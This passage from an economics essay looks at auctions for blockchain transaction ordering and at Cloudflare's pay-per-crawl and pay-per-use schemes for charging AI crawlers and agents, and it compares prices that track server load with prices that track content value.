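Flashbots would therefore auction the opportunities. Bots would run inside secure hardware that lets them see waiting transactions but trade only after a user's transaction, and they would bid for the place directly behind it. If the opportunity is worth $1, competition should push the winning bid close to $1. That is about what bots would have spent on 99 attempts at 1 cent each, but the chain would process one transaction instead of 99.

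This changes who owns the opportunity, so it is closer to a Coasean remedy than a Pigouvian one. If the chain owns the opportunity and can sell it, bots no longer have a reason to waste resources racing to claim it. The same idea could help with agents that repeatedly check a website for a cancelled booking, since the site could sell or allocate places on a waiting list.

Flashbots has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it concedes that an auction takes time, which limits how fast a chain can produce blocks. Users also have to trust the hardware with their private transactions. Selling priority doesn't guarantee that failed attempts will stop, either. Arbitrum already sells faster access, and Wu and Öz cite evidence that about 22 per cent of transactions sent that way still fail.

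### Charging AI crawlers

Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages, for instance to train AI models or answer users' questions. In 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, introduced "pay per crawl". According to Cloudflare, a site owner can let a crawler in free, block it or charge it a flat price per request. A crawler that has agreed to pay gets the page. Otherwise it gets a standard web error, "402 Payment Required", and the price. In December 2025, Cloudflare added more flexible pricing and a way for crawlers to look up which sites charge, according to *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025).

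Uptake of pay per crawl is hard to judge but looks small. WotWP's *Can you charge AI bots for reading your site?* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 it was still open only to sites that Cloudflare had accepted into its test, and that nobody had published what crawlers pay. A crawler that refuses the price doesn't get the page, so a price that every crawler refuses works as a block. Without figures on payments or traffic, we can't tell whether the charge has made any crawler more careful.

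Newer schemes charge other programs as well as crawlers. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a Cloudflare service that can charge any program, in digital currency, for a web page, a dataset or the use of a tool. The service was in closed beta by October, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026). Cloudflare says that businesses including the search company Ceramic.ai and the investors' site Stocktwits already charge agents through it. In June, Amazon's cloud business also began letting publishers charge agents per request, according to The Defiant, a financial news site.

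Lohe's example prices have different purposes. One is $0.001 plus $0.01 per megabyte for uploading a file, so a 1-megabyte upload costs 1.1 cents and a 100-megabyte upload costs about $1. This price roughly follows the load on the server, although it doesn't rise when the server is busy. Another is $0.99 for each customer complaint that an agent resolves, payable only if it succeeds. This price follows the value of the result, regardless of how much computing it took.

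### Do the prices follow load or value?

Shahidi and colleagues describe pay per crawl as Pigouvian, which is accurate if a site charges roughly what it costs to serve a page. But the site's owner can choose any price, and Cloudflare presents the scheme mainly as a way to pay people for their content.

In July 2026, Cloudflare began turning pay per crawl into "Pay Per Use". Conroy writes in *Making AI search smarter* that crawling is "a crude measure of value", because an AI system may crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. In one version of Pay Per Use, Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their pages appear in its search results.

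This makes the payment a better guide to value and a worse guide to load. Suppose it costs a site 0.01 cents to serve a page, and it could charge either 0.1 cents per crawl or 1 cent per use:

| Page | Cost of serving it | Payment per crawl | Payment per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched once, used in 1,000 answers | $0.0001 | $0.001 | $10 |
| Fetched 1,000 times, never used | $0.10 | $1 | $0 |

If server load is the only harm, the cost column gives the Pigouvian charge. The price per crawl is ten times too high here, but it rises with the load, whereas the price per use falls to zero for the crawler that burdens the site most. Cloudflare estimates that more than half of the traffic from well-behaved crawlers goes to fetching pages that haven't changed, and a charge for load would discourage those fetches.

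A royalty for using content addresses a different problem from a congestion charge. Lohe says that AI crawlers request content between a hundred and tens of thousands of times for every visitor they send back, so sites that depend on advertising lose income when an AI system answers the question instead. Some of that loss is ordinary competition, but writers will write too little if they receive nothing for work that others find useful, and a royalty could correct that. A site that also has heavy traffic needs a congestion charge as well.

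Payment for use is also harder to check. Cloudflare can count crawls on its own network, but Southern notes that Pay Per Use relies on buyers to report their uses. An AI company therefore supplies the figures for its own bill and saves money by underreporting.

Most of the money so far seems to come from private deals rather than posted prices. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They say that companies still mostly negotiate these deals one by one and that nobody has settled how to value content. Small sites can rarely afford to negotiate, which is a reason to want a posted price.

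Charging crawlers also requires a credible threat to refuse them service. In July, Cloudflare announced that from September 15 it would by default block crawlers that gather training data from pages with advertisements (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). Google is harder to refuse because, according to Weiss and colleagues, it uses one crawler for both search and AI and supplies about 88 per cent of the visitors who reach sites through referrals. A site that blocks this crawler until Google pays risks losing most of those visitors.

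The most direct attempt to reduce load is to give crawlers hints about when to return, instead of charging for crawling. Cloudflare can see when pages change, and its chief executive says that OpenAI pays for these hints, according to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*. If a page changes once a day and a crawler checks it ten times, a reliable hint could eliminate nine of those visits. This saves computing for OpenAI and bandwidth for the site, and nobody has to estimate the damage from a visit.
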